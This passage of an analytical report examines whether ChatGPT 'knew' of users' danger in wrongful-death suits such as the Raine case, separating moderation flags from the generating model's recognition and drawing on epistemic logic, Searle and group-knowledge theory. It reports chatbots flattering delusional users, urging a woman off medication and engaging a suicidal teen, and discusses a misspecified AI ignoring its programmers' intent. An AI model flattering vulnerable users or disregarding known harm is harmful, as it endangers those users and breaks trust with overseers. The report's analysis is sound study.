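# Did the chatbot know? System-level detection and model-level understanding in chatbot harm cases

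## The parts of a chatbot and the claim that it "knew"

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after about seven months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC, filed the *First Amended Complaint* in San Francisco Superior Court. It alleges that Adam's decline followed a pattern that "OpenAI's own systems tracked but never stopped."

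The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI contests the case. In November 2025 the company told the court that ChatGPT did not cause the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also accuses the family of quoting the chat logs selectively. Thubron notes in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the logs OpenAI cites in its filing are under seal, so outsiders mostly have the passages the plaintiffs chose to print.

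The Raine suit is now one of many against OpenAI. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve of them and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among the twelve, along with four other wrongful death claims over users aged 17 to 48. By December 1, 2026 the number of suits had reached 33, according to a short local report, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which determines whether the stricter rules of product liability apply. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, also from December 1, describes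 families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. No ruling on the merits of the Raine case had come to light by then.

Maria Raine puts the charge more plainly in CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*: "It knew he was suicidal with a plan." "It" covers several pieces of software, and one can detect a danger while another writes the replies without that information. Whether the chatbot knew depends on which piece "it" refers to and what counts as knowing.

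### One message through the product

In this report, the product system is everything that runs the service, including the language model that writes the replies (the generating model), other models, stored data, instructions, routing rules and human reviewers.

When a user sends a message, the service adds it to the end of a longer text, called the context, and passes the whole text to the generating model. The context usually includes the earlier conversation, some instructions from the company, and any saved memories, which are also text. OpenAI turned the memory feature on by default in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT when Adam used it, and the plaintiffs allege that the stored notes included his age. The generating model can use a note like that only if it is in the context. Otherwise, the product system contains the information in a database that the generating model doesn't see.

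A company can also give a model instructions by training it to follow certain rules, which then shape its replies without appearing in the context. OpenAI sets out its rules in a document called the Model Spec. The plaintiffs allege that from May 2024, OpenAI instructed the model to give users who brought up suicide room to feel heard and never to quit the conversation. If so, a chatbot that keeps talking to a suicidal user may be following OpenAI's instructions, whether or not it registered the danger.

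A copy of the user's sentence may also go to a moderation classifier, a separate model that scores messages or images for categories such as self-harm and writes no replies. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's moderation technology "ran silently behind every conversation" and scored every message and image that Adam uploaded. By their count, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm. They plead all this "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it to be true but lack first-hand knowledge, so OpenAI's engineers might describe the system differently.

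A score has no effect until someone writes a rule that connects it to an action. The mildest rule only logs a flag, which marks that the message met some threshold. Other rules could show a crisis line on the screen, block the reply, pass the conversation to a different model or a human reviewer, or close the account. The Raines allege that OpenAI had the means to stop dangerous conversations and to send messages for human review, and that it never stopped one of Adam's. They also write that the company's technology could look for patterns across whole conversations, and that such an analysis "would have revealed" textbook warning signs. If nobody ran that analysis on Adam's conversations, as "would have" implies, it detected nothing in them.

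The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reprints the complaint in another suit against OpenAI, brought by a woman suing as Jane Doe, who says that a ChatGPT user stalked her. She alleges that an automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it, and that a human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake and restored it. The Raines, by contrast, allege that flags accumulated and no action followed. Neither set of allegations depends on how the generating model interpreted the messages.

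A refusal can be hard to trace to one part of a chatbot, because the user sees much the same apologetic sentence whichever part produced it. To show that OpenAI could have cut Adam's conversations short, the Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, point out that ChatGPT declines to reproduce copyrighted books and certain images of public figures. That is a reasonable argument about what was feasible, but within a few paragraphs they attribute such refusals both to moderation technology that blocks users and to "post-training", the later stage of training in which a company teaches a model how to behave. Moderation technology of this kind is a separate filter that stops the request, whereas a model trained to decline writes the refusal itself.

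### How a reply and a score come about

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "I could really use a", it might assign 20% to "break", 12% to "hand" and tiny probabilities to thousands of other tokens (these numbers are invented). The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred runs.

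The generating model turns input text into probabilities through many layers of arithmetic, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. If the model represents the fact that a user is in danger at all, it does so in its activations. Saying that the model represented the risk means that its activations carried information about it, so that some pattern in them differed from what it would have been if the user had been safe. This claim doesn't require the model to have feelings or be conscious.

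A classifier can use arithmetic very similar to a language model's, but it processes the text once and outputs only a few numbers, one per category, such as 0.62 for self-harm and 0.03 for violence. Engineers typically build a classifier by collecting examples that people have labelled and adjusting the model until its numbers match the labels. The self-harm score therefore measures how closely a message resembles the examples labelled "self-harm", rather than how much danger its writer is in.

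The classifier and the language model can be different networks running on different machines. When they are, nothing computed inside one is available to the other, even if the company made the classifier by retraining a copy of the language model. The classifier's score can influence the reply only if an engineer connects the two, for example by having the system add a warning to the model's context or send the conversation to a more cautious model.

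This distinction is less clear in some designs. A company could compute its risk score directly from the activations of the model that writes the replies, and a high score would then be evidence about that model. The plaintiffs' description of the moderation system does not establish whether or how OpenAI connected that system to the generating model.

The generating model processes the user's words itself and may detect danger in them without a classifier's help. In the Raines' account, the last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, but they read ChatGPT's reply to it as an admission that it understood. If they are right on both points, the generating model recognized a danger that the classifier missed. A flag is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the generating model to have registered anything.

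### Four claims inside one word

"It knew" can mean at least four things, and each asks for more than the one before.

1. Detection: some part of the product system registered a sign of risk.
2. Recognition: the generating model itself represented the risk during that conversation.
3. Use: that representation was able to influence the reply.
4. Indifference: the reply gave the risk little weight, although the model recognised it, could use it and had a safer reply available.

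One part of a chatbot system can flag a risk that the chatbot's reply doesn't address, as in this invented example. A user writes that she has given her dog to her sister, who will want the company after this weekend. The chatbot replies that this was a kind thing to do and offers to draft a feeding schedule. A separate moderation classifier scores the message at 0.62 for self-harm, and a rule flags it because the score is above 0.5, but nothing else happens. Months later, someone finds the log and says that the chatbot knew.

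The flag in the log shows that the system detected the danger. But suppose the generating model processed the message as one about rehoming a pet, and nothing in its activations marked the user as being in danger. The model would then not have recognised what the system had detected, and she would have received the same reply as someone moving into a flat that doesn't allow dogs.

Or suppose that the activations did carry the information, but the later computation that determines the output words didn't use it. Information can be present at one layer of a network and have no effect on the output, whereas we expect a person who has noticed something to be able to act on it. A model can therefore recognize something without using that information in its response.

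Now suppose the information can shape the reply, but the model has been instructed, through training or the context, to take every message at face value and never question a user's motives. The company has then ruled out the safer reply, which was to ask what happens after the weekend, and blame for the feeding schedule would fall largely on whoever wrote the instruction. The feeding schedule begins to look like indifference only if there was no such instruction and the model was free and able to ask the question. Even then, "caring" means only giving weight to the risk when choosing a reply.

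The transcript and the log are identical in all of these versions. Showing more than detection requires evidence about the generating model. To show recognition, the evidence must establish what the model represented during that conversation, and it can come from the model's replies or its activations. To show use, it must also establish that changing the representation could have changed the reply. Showing indifference requires all of this evidence, as well as proof that the model could have given a safer reply and that nothing else, such as an instruction, explains the choice.

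The claims also nest. The generating model is part of the product system, so if the model recognised the risk, some part of the system detected it. Use requires recognition, and indifference requires use. A reader should therefore be no more confident in a later claim than in an earlier one. Someone who is certain of detection, and who gives each further claim an 80% chance provided the one before it holds, should put indifference at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The 80% is only illustrative, and a reader who thinks it too high will get a much lower result.

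We rarely need these distinctions with people. When a school counsellor reads a worrying note, the same person notices the problem, understands it and can act on it, so we easily move from "she read it" to "she knew and did nothing". We carry this habit over to chatbots. Edelson PC write variously that OpenAI's "systems" tracked the crisis, that "the product" recognised a medical emergency, and that ChatGPT recognised suicidal intent, as if these were one observer. That may be good enough for a product liability suit, since the company supplied the whole product and answers for how its parts work together, but it is not enough to support a conclusion about what language models understand.

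Other litigants have been more careful with the word "knew". The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI over the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes her lawyers' claim that the chatbot either "failed to connect the dots" or "was never properly designed to recognize the threat", which leaves open whether it recognized the threat. Curley's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a suit over the same shooting, argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That dispute is about what the company knew, and the company is distinct from both the classifier and the generating model.

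Evidence about what a chatbot knew can come from moderation flags, the chatbot's own words, controlled tests, and measurements of a model's activations. Later sections cover each kind separately and explain which of the four claims it can support.

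## Knowledge in the product and knowledge in the model

The Raines' lawyers could be right that "the product" recognised a medical emergency even if the generating model recognised nothing. Whether a whole can know something that its parts don't is an old question. Logicians have asked it about computer networks, and philosophers have asked it about juries, ships' crews and police departments. Many of them think it can, but they disagree about what it takes, including whether a flag that nobody reads is enough.

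### Distributed knowledge

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, describes what someone knows by listing the situations consistent with their information. A person knows a fact if it is true in all of those situations. A poker player who holds the ace of spades knows that her opponent doesn't have it, because he doesn't have it in any deal consistent with her hand.

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), a textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, extends this idea to groups. In the book's example, Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob doesn't love Carol. Neither knows whom Bob loves, but their combined information implies that it is Susan. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with its members' combined information.

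Let Kᵢ be the set of situations that member i's information doesn't rule out. The group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact holds throughout the intersection of these sets, which is the set of situations that no member can rule out. Every member knows the fact if it holds throughout their union, which is the set of situations that at least one member can't rule out. The second test is at least as hard to pass because the union contains the intersection.

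Suppose a product has two detectors that never make mistakes. A moderation classifier identifies whether a user is at risk or safe, and an age estimator identifies whether a user is a minor or an adult. Neither detector's output carries any information about what the other detects. The user is a minor at risk.

| Situation | Does the classifier leave it open? | Does the age estimator leave it open? | Do both leave it open? |
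|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, safe | No | No | No |
| Adult, at risk | Yes | No | No |
| Minor, safe | No | Yes | No |
| Minor, at risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each detector leaves two situations open, and the only one they share is that the user is a minor at risk. This is therefore distributed knowledge in the product, although neither detector establishes it alone. Three situations are open for at least one detector, so the strongest conclusion that both detectors separately support is that the user isn't a safe adult.

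Next, we add the generating model and suppose that nothing in it separates the four situations. The intersection stays the same because the model rules none of them out, so the product's distributed knowledge is unchanged. The union grows to all four, so there is no longer anything about the user's age or safety that every part knows. The generating model, which writes the replies, has none of the product's distributed knowledge about the user.

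In this sense, a product can easily know what its language model doesn't, but the sense is a very generous one. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (2025) describes distributed knowledge as hypothetical: it is what the members could learn if they combined what they know. *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) notes that whatever any member knows is automatically distributed knowledge in the group. *Comparing Knowledge* (2025) shows that a merged group leaves open exactly the possibilities that both groups left open, so adding members never reduces distributed knowledge. A company could therefore increase its product's distributed knowledge by adding a database of users' birthdays, even if no other component ever read it.

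Two logs that nobody has compared are much like that database. An investigator who reads both after a death can work out in a minute that the user was a minor at risk. It is then easy to assume, mistakenly, that the product had already drawn that conclusion.

Distributed knowledge becomes actual knowledge when the members share their information. *Learning What Others Know* (2021) calls this step resolving distributed knowledge. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, which introduced the notion of distributed knowledge, Halpern and Moses treat communication as changing a system's state of knowledge. But it matters which component receives the information. If the two detectors sent their results to a rule that puts a crisis line on the screen, the rule would have the combined fact, but the generating model would still lack it.

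The logic ascribes knowledge generously in another way, which could mislead us about the generating model. On the textbook's definition, an agent knows everything that follows from its information. A model that received a worrying message would count as knowing whatever a perfect reasoner could infer from it, even if the model never made those inferences. By the textbook's own account, a child who isn't very bright might fail to work out what he "knows" in this sense, and then couldn't act on it. Its opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, says that it is useful to ascribe knowledge "even to wires", and that an agent need not be able to answer questions from what it knows. That definition suits people who design networks, but it can't establish recognition, which is a claim about what the model's activations carried.

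The example also assumes that the detectors never make mistakes, because in this logic nobody can know something false. A real classifier's score of 0.62 makes it more likely that the user is at risk, but doesn't rule out that the user is safe. Strictly speaking, two fallible detectors might leave all four situations possible, and the product could have at most good evidence that the user is a minor at risk.

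### The Chinese Room

People who say that the product knew probably mean something more than distributed knowledge and closer to understanding. Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) gives the best-known argument about whether a whole can understand what its part does not. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols purely by shape and passing certain symbols out in response to others. His answers eventually look exactly like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, since he has everything the program could give a computer and still understands nothing.

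According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers by having the man memorise all of it, so that he can leave the room and do every step in his head. The whole system is now inside him, but he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand, because they can also be described as processing information.

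The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* collects much of the criticism of the memorising step. Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though we couldn't solve them ourselves, so something inside the man might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Cole and Block argue that the man would not become the system by memorising it, and that the result would be more like two people in one head, one of whom speaks only English. These replies seem right that a part's ignorance doesn't settle what the whole understands, but they don't prove that the whole understands anything. Searle complains that the systems reply simply assumes it does.

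In Searle's Chinese room, the man does the job of a processor, which carries out instructions one at a time. The language model that generates a chatbot's answers is closer to the whole room, meaning the rulebook together with the man who follows it, than to the man alone. A moderation classifier would be a second room, which receives a copy of each message and sends a score elsewhere. The systems reply, which attributes understanding to the whole room, is attractive because everything in the room helps to produce the same answers. If nothing passes between the classifier and the generating model, the systems reply gives us no reason to credit the model with what happens in the classifier.

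If Searle is right, no program literally understands anything, so neither the generating model nor the classifier does. "The product knew" would be a figure of speech, as when we say that a door knows when to open because it has a photoelectric cell. Claims of recognition could still be true, because recognition doesn't depend on literal understanding. Searle also holds that whatever meaning a computer's symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. On his view, only a person could have understood the danger, perhaps someone at the company.

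### Otto's notebook and the unread flag

Searle moved the rulebook into the man's head, whereas Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that part of a mind can lie outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes whatever he needs to remember. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it.

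Clark and Chalmers count a record as a belief only if its owner relies on it as Otto relies on his notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get the information, and automatically trusts what he finds. They are less sure whether he must also have consciously accepted the information in the past.

Suppose the knower is the generating model and its notebook is the moderation log. If the log's contents never enter the context, a flag in the log fails every condition. The model can't access the flag or consult it before replying, so it never comes to trust it. Nor did the model accept the flag in the past, because a different program wrote it. A saved memory does much better if the software puts it into the context every time, because it is then available whenever the model writes a reply. Whether a flag meets the conditions therefore depends heavily on how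 the product routes it.

The company has a better claim to the log, since its employees can presumably open it. But Clark and Chalmers say there might be a problem if Otto's notebook were often unavailable when he needed it, because the information couldn't guide his actions as a belief does. A company is rather like Otto if its staff check the log before deciding what to do about an account, but a log they never check can't guide the company's actions in this way.

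Clark and Chalmers also describe a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street, so he walks there. The company could test a flag the same way by changing the score from 0.62 to 0.03, keeping everything else fixed and running the conversation again. If the reply, the screen and what happens to the account all stay the same, the score wasn't guiding the product. Outsiders could hardly run this test.

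Many people will deny that Otto believes anything about the museum until he reads the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that we *ought* to use "belief" broadly enough to include him, but they don't claim that ordinary usage already does. The conclusion about the unread flag is the same whether or not they are right. If a notebook that Otto constantly uses isn't part of what he believes, a record that the model never receives can hardly be part of what it knows.

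### Groups that act on what they know

Most accounts of group knowledge require more than information that someone could combine. In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, Bird asks when a collection of people becomes more than the sum of its members, and when such a group knows something. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, quote the three conditions he set in earlier work. The group must produce outputs that state something, have mechanisms that make those outputs more likely to be true, and use the outputs in its actions or further thinking. According to Pharr, in *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?*, Bird's main example is the community of semiconductor physicists, who can together know something that no single physicist knows.

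A self-harm flag arguably meets the first two conditions, because it amounts to a statement about a message and the engineers who trained the classifier were trying to make such statements accurate. That leaves the third condition, which requires the flag to feed into action. A flag that triggers a human review meets it, but one that is only logged does not unless someone uses the log.

Hiller and Randall (2023), in *Pluralism About Group Knowledge*, discuss two cases that come close to this. In the first, which they take from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, members of a police department each have a piece of information about a missing boy. Together the pieces show which neighbourhood he is in, but the officers never combine them. Hiller and Randall say the department doesn't know where he is, because nobody had set it up to put the pieces together. In the second case, a computer collates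 the same pieces, a light goes on and a printout goes to someone outside the department. They say the department now knows where the boy is, although none of its officers does.

The unread flag falls between the two cases. A machine has already drawn the conclusion, as in the second, but the conclusion is not used, as in the first. Hiller and Randall's treatment of archives helps a little. They say that a group with an established practice of consulting its archive knows what is in it, even during a network failure, whereas a group without such a practice is merely disposed to find out. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a company that regularly used its moderation logs, for example to close accounts, knew what the logs contained even when nobody opened the entry for a particular user.

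Lackey would reject that case unless someone had read the entry. On her view, a group has a justified belief only if some of the members responsible for its beliefs hold it themselves. Hiller and Randall report her example of a United Nations commission whose 47 members feed data into a computer. The computer works out that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and sends this result to a newspaper, while every member remains unaware of it. Lackey argues that knowledge should connect with action, but if the commission then had to vote on more funding for programmes for Latinos, its members would vote no for lack of evidence. Hiller and Randall reply that this group doesn't use its information by polling its members. They compare it to the USS *Palau*, a navy ship that steers correctly although nobody in the crew knows its exact location.

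Kallestrup takes a position between them in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (2022). He argues that some group knowledge doesn't reduce to what the members know but still depends on facts about the members. That would make it hard to say that a company knows something just because its logs record it.

The dispute between Lackey and her critics is hard to settle, but a chatbot could easily be as divided as her commission. In the case of the user who gave away her dog, a rule might respond to the classifier's score by displaying a crisis line, while the generating model, which never receives the score, offers to draft a feeding schedule. On Hiller and Randall's account, there would be a good case that the product knew she was at risk, because one of its actions depended on that information. The model would still have offered the feeding schedule without that information.

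### What follows for the model and for the company

None of these accounts lets us infer what the model knew from what the product knew. In the four-situation example, the product has distributed knowledge of a fact that the generating model doesn't know, and Hiller and Randall explicitly allow that a group can know something none of its members knows. A lawyer who proves that the product knew a user was in danger has therefore not proved that the model recognized the danger, let alone that it was indifferent to it.

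The model's ignorance also doesn't clear the company. If a hospital laboratory finds a dangerous result and files it without telling the ward, the doctor may send the patient home without knowing about it. We wouldn't clear the hospital because the doctor didn't know; we would ask who decided where laboratory results go. A chatbot company makes the same kind of decision when it chooses whether a score reaches the generating model, a human reviewer or only a log. If the model didn't know, that may be because of how the company built the product.

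The company does not automatically know everything its model recognises. LSE's *Who Knows?* describes a jury that does not know the defendant is guilty, even though every member does, because the jury is bound by its own standards of evidence. One member's knowledge would be enough for the group to have distributed knowledge, but not for the jury itself to know. Similarly, a company could truthfully say that it did not know what its generating model had recognised in one conversation among millions.

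That defence has limits, even on an account as strict as Lackey's. One of her objections to Bird is that his view can't properly separate groups that should have known something, because the information was accessible to them, from groups we can't hold responsible. If no responsible person at a company ever read the flags, then on her account the company didn't know about them, but perhaps it should have.

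## The argument that chatbots understand harm but do not care about it

A moderation flag is poor evidence about the model that writes the replies, but anyone can question that model directly. If a user asks ChatGPT whether it is wrong to feed someone's delusions, it will readily say yes and can explain how to avoid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build an argument on answers like these in *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), an essay in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument appears under the heading "The AI Knows Better — It Just Doesn't Care".

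Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In their book, they argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and in the essay they present today's chatbots as an early sign of that danger. The essay is about psychosis, not suicide, and its argument does not involve moderation classifiers. Their evidence that chatbots "know better" is what the chatbots say when asked.

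### John and his friends

The essay collects press reports from 2025 about people whose delusions grew while they talked to chatbots. In one, from Futurism, ChatGPT persuaded a woman who had been managing her schizophrenia that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication, and she went into crisis. When a user drifts towards grandiose ideas, Yudkowsky and Soares write, ChatGPT calls the user brilliant and keeps escalating, although it can describe why this is wrong. They ask the reader to imagine a man named John who behaves the same way:

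1. John says that inflaming psychosis is bad, even in people who are predisposed to it.
2. He says that flattering someone on the edge of psychosis, and calling them a genius who is uncovering the universe's secrets, tends to inflame it.
3. When he talks to friends who are on the edge of psychosis, he flatters them a lot and often tells them exactly that.

Nobody should hand John a great deal of power, they conclude, whatever his reasons and however much he helps other people.

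The list leaves out whether John can tell which of his friends are on the edge of psychosis. We assume he can because they are his friends and most of us would notice. But if he mistook a friend's talk of secret discoveries for an enthusiasm for physics, he would still believe the first two premises and act as the third describes, and he would be obtuse rather than callous. A chatbot can likewise affirm that flattery feeds psychosis without registering that the user it is flattering is ill. To conclude that John is indifferent, we need to add that he saw his friend's condition and could have said something better.

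The conclusion about power doesn't depend on these additions, since John would also be a bad person to put in charge if he were obtuse. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the exact reason for his behaviour doesn't matter. Their essay therefore supports distrusting chatbots better than it supports the claim in its heading.

One of their examples comes closer to filling the gap. Allan Brooks, whose story the New York Times reported, fell into a delusional state while talking to one chatbot and got out of it partly by asking another for its opinion. The second chatbot, which had not been part of the earlier conversation, quickly identified the first one's claims as ungrounded. The journalists then found that the second chatbot could fall into the same behaviour as the first. So a model can recognise a delusion in one conversation and feed one in another. That makes it hard to argue that the model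 simply lacks the ability to recognise delusions, but we still don't know whether it recognised the one it fed.

Yudkowsky and Soares blame "brittle proxies," goals a model learns in training that resemble what the developer wanted but diverge from it in unfamiliar conditions. For instance, a model that raters reward for being helpful might learn to say whatever pleases people. They don't accuse chatbots of plotting. They point out that when a hedge fund manager comes under ChatGPT's influence, it doesn't try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more, as a system trying to cause psychosis might.

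### The genie that knew

MIRI's writers made a similar argument long before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote an essay around the line "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering people who thought that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what its makers wanted, and would therefore do it.

Bensinger had in mind a future superintelligence that grows out of a much simpler program. Programmers give the simple program a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and it acts to get the highest score. The programmers don't fully understand human values, so the rule is slightly wrong. The system later becomes intelligent enough to see what they meant, but it still follows the original rule. It has no reason to correct the mistake, because the rule doesn't reward corrections.

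A commenter in the forum thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* gives a standard example, in which a superintelligence with the goal of making humans happy puts them all on a dopamine drip. It listens to their protests and understands that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but "it just won't care". Matthew Barnett, who disputes several of MIRI's arguments, adds in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that such a system cares a great deal about pursuing its utility function exactly, but not about what the programmers intended.

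In the 2013 argument, we know the system's goal because the programmers wrote it down, and we work out how the system would behave. In the 2025 argument, we have to infer what a chatbot cares about from its behaviour. This is harder because nobody wrote a utility function for ChatGPT and many different causes could produce the same reply. Bensinger's essay gives a good reason to think a system *could* understand without caring, but it doesn't show whether a particular chatbot does, and it was about machines far more capable than the chatbots of 2025.

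### What caring would look like

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite how long the problem lasted. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that, by its own account, made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, or too ready to flatter users and agree with them. Within three days the company had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", but ChatGPT went on flattering people through the summer. A note to the essay acknowledges some progress, citing OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 had cut sycophantic replies in targeted tests from 14.5% to less than 6%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to suppress most of the visible problem in time, but say this would leave its cause untouched. They may be right, but this means that a fall in the number of cases wouldn't count against them, so the claim that chatbots don't care needs a different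 test.

If caring means giving weight to a risk when choosing a reply, a caring chatbot's replies should change when only the risk changes. This should hold across many contexts, such as the first message and the three-hundredth, or a plea for help and a short story whose hero resembles the user. It should also hold when the safer reply means giving up something the chatbot otherwise pursues, such as the user's approval or a finished task. A chatbot gives up almost nothing by adding a helpline number to an otherwise unchanged reply, so doing this is weak evidence of caring.

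A small invented calculation shows why one bad reply can't settle the matter. Suppose a model must choose between a flattering reply and a frank one. The flattering reply earns 4 more points of approval but does 20 points of harm if the user is psychotic. Let p be the model's estimate of the probability that the user is psychotic, and let w be the weight it gives to harm, where 1 is full weight. The model chooses the frank reply only if

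w × p × 20 > 4, which is the same as w × p > 0.2.

A model that gives harm full weight but estimates only a 10% chance that the user is psychotic scores the expected harm of flattering him at 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so it flatters him. A model that is certain he is psychotic but gives harm a tenth of full weight gets the same score, 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so it flatters him too. Their replies are identical, even though the first model failed to recognize the danger and the second recognized it but hardly cared.

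A language model needn't compute anything like this sum, but the difficulty remains. An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by telling the model that the user is psychotic, as some controlled tests do with other risks. If the model believes this, p rises to about 1. The model that cares then switches to the frank reply, unlike the model that hardly cares.

### Other explanations of the same replies

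People often know things that don't come to mind when they need them. A doctor who could tell an examiner that two drugs interact badly may still prescribe both on a busy afternoon. Similarly, a chatbot might use its knowledge of psychosis when someone asks about psychosis, but not when a user wants help with his theory of time travel. Brooks's second chatbot fits this explanation because he had asked it to assess the claims, much as an examiner would ask about the drugs. An experimenter could test the explanation by reminding a chatbot that flattery can feed delusions, without revealing anything about the user. If the replies became safer, the model probably had the knowledge but wasn't using it.

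*A Simple Model of AI "Psychosis"* explains more specifically what goes wrong in long conversations. It draws on the theory that a language model infers what sort of person wrote the text so far and continues as that person. The model makes this inference afresh for every reply, and each new message adds detail about who the two speakers are. If a chatbot has spent two hundred messages hailing a user as a prophet, the most natural next message is one a believer would write. On this account, much of what looks like flattery is gullibility, because the character the model is playing comes to share the user's view of things and so doesn't recognise the illness.

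We could test this by keeping the user's messages and replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with sober ones. If its next reply were also sober, that would show its own earlier replies had caused it to drift. Some researchers instead look for this drift in a model's activations. Saved memories could make the problem worse, as John David Pressman argues in *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* (2025). A user can otherwise escape a shared delusion by opening a new conversation, but saved memories may carry the delusion into it.

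A chatbot may also be doing what its developer told it to do. The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, allege in their complaint that OpenAI's rules originally required a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that", when a user asked about self-harm. They say OpenAI dropped this rule on May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, and replaced it with instructions never to quit such conversations and to "not encourage or enable self-harm". They also allege that on February 12, 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its category of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations" and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

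*News Alert* (2025), a press sheet about the amended complaint, adds that the rule against quitting stayed in force after February. It also says the rules gave three steps for users with mental health problems: acknowledge the emotion, provide reassurance and continue engagement. These are the plaintiffs' descriptions of the Model Spec, and they mix short quotations with paraphrase. The exact wording matters because an instruction to keep talking would excuse much more than an instruction to keep talking while urging the user to get help. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times would, if true, suggest that it wasn't only trying to keep him engaged. The press sheet also takes "imminent" to mean harm happening at that very second, but the word could easily cover a plan for the same evening.

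Edelson PC calls the 2024 rules an "unresolvable contradiction". That seems too strong, since crisis line volunteers stay on the phone with suicidal callers without encouraging them. Even if the complaint describes the rules correctly, they are a poor explanation for any reply that encouraged or helped Adam to harm himself, because the plaintiffs themselves say the rules prohibited such replies. However, they also say OpenAI weakened this prohibition two months before he died.

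They also point to the change in Adam's use after February, when the rules changed. According to *News Alert*, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. But these figures describe Adam's messages, and a worsening crisis could have produced them under any rules. Isolating the effect of the rules would require running the same conversation under the old and new rules and comparing the replies. OpenAI could do this if it kept the relevant versions of the model. Outsiders can change the instructions in a model's context, but they can't easily remove rules it learned in training.

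Sometimes a model may have no effective action available. A chatbot that can only write text can't phone a relative or go to the user's house, and the user may already have rejected every suggestion to call a helpline. This could excuse some poor replies to suicidal users. It is a weak defence in the psychosis cases, because the chatbot could have stopped telling users they were geniuses. An experimenter could give the model another option, such as passing the conversation to a trained person, and see whether it used that option more often as the risk rose.

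The model may instead not know what a good reply would be. Yudkowsky and Soares say that chatbots can describe how not to induce psychosis, but giving general advice is easier than finding the right reply to a frightened man. People also disagree about what the right reply is. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Craziness Notes* quotes Yudkowsky's response to a test that judged models by the standards of human therapy, including the use of gentle, open-ended questions. Yudkowsky praised the work but rejected the standard. He doubted that current models were smart enough to be therapists, and thought it might be wiser for them to concentrate on getting the person to therapy. If he is right about their abilities, a model could give the risk plenty of weight and still reply badly. To test whether a model knew better, we could show it the conversation as if it were someone else's and ask it to rank several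 replies, including its own. If it ranked its own reply last, that would be strong evidence that it could recognize a better one, although it might not have been using that knowledge when it wrote the reply.

### Disputes over the argument

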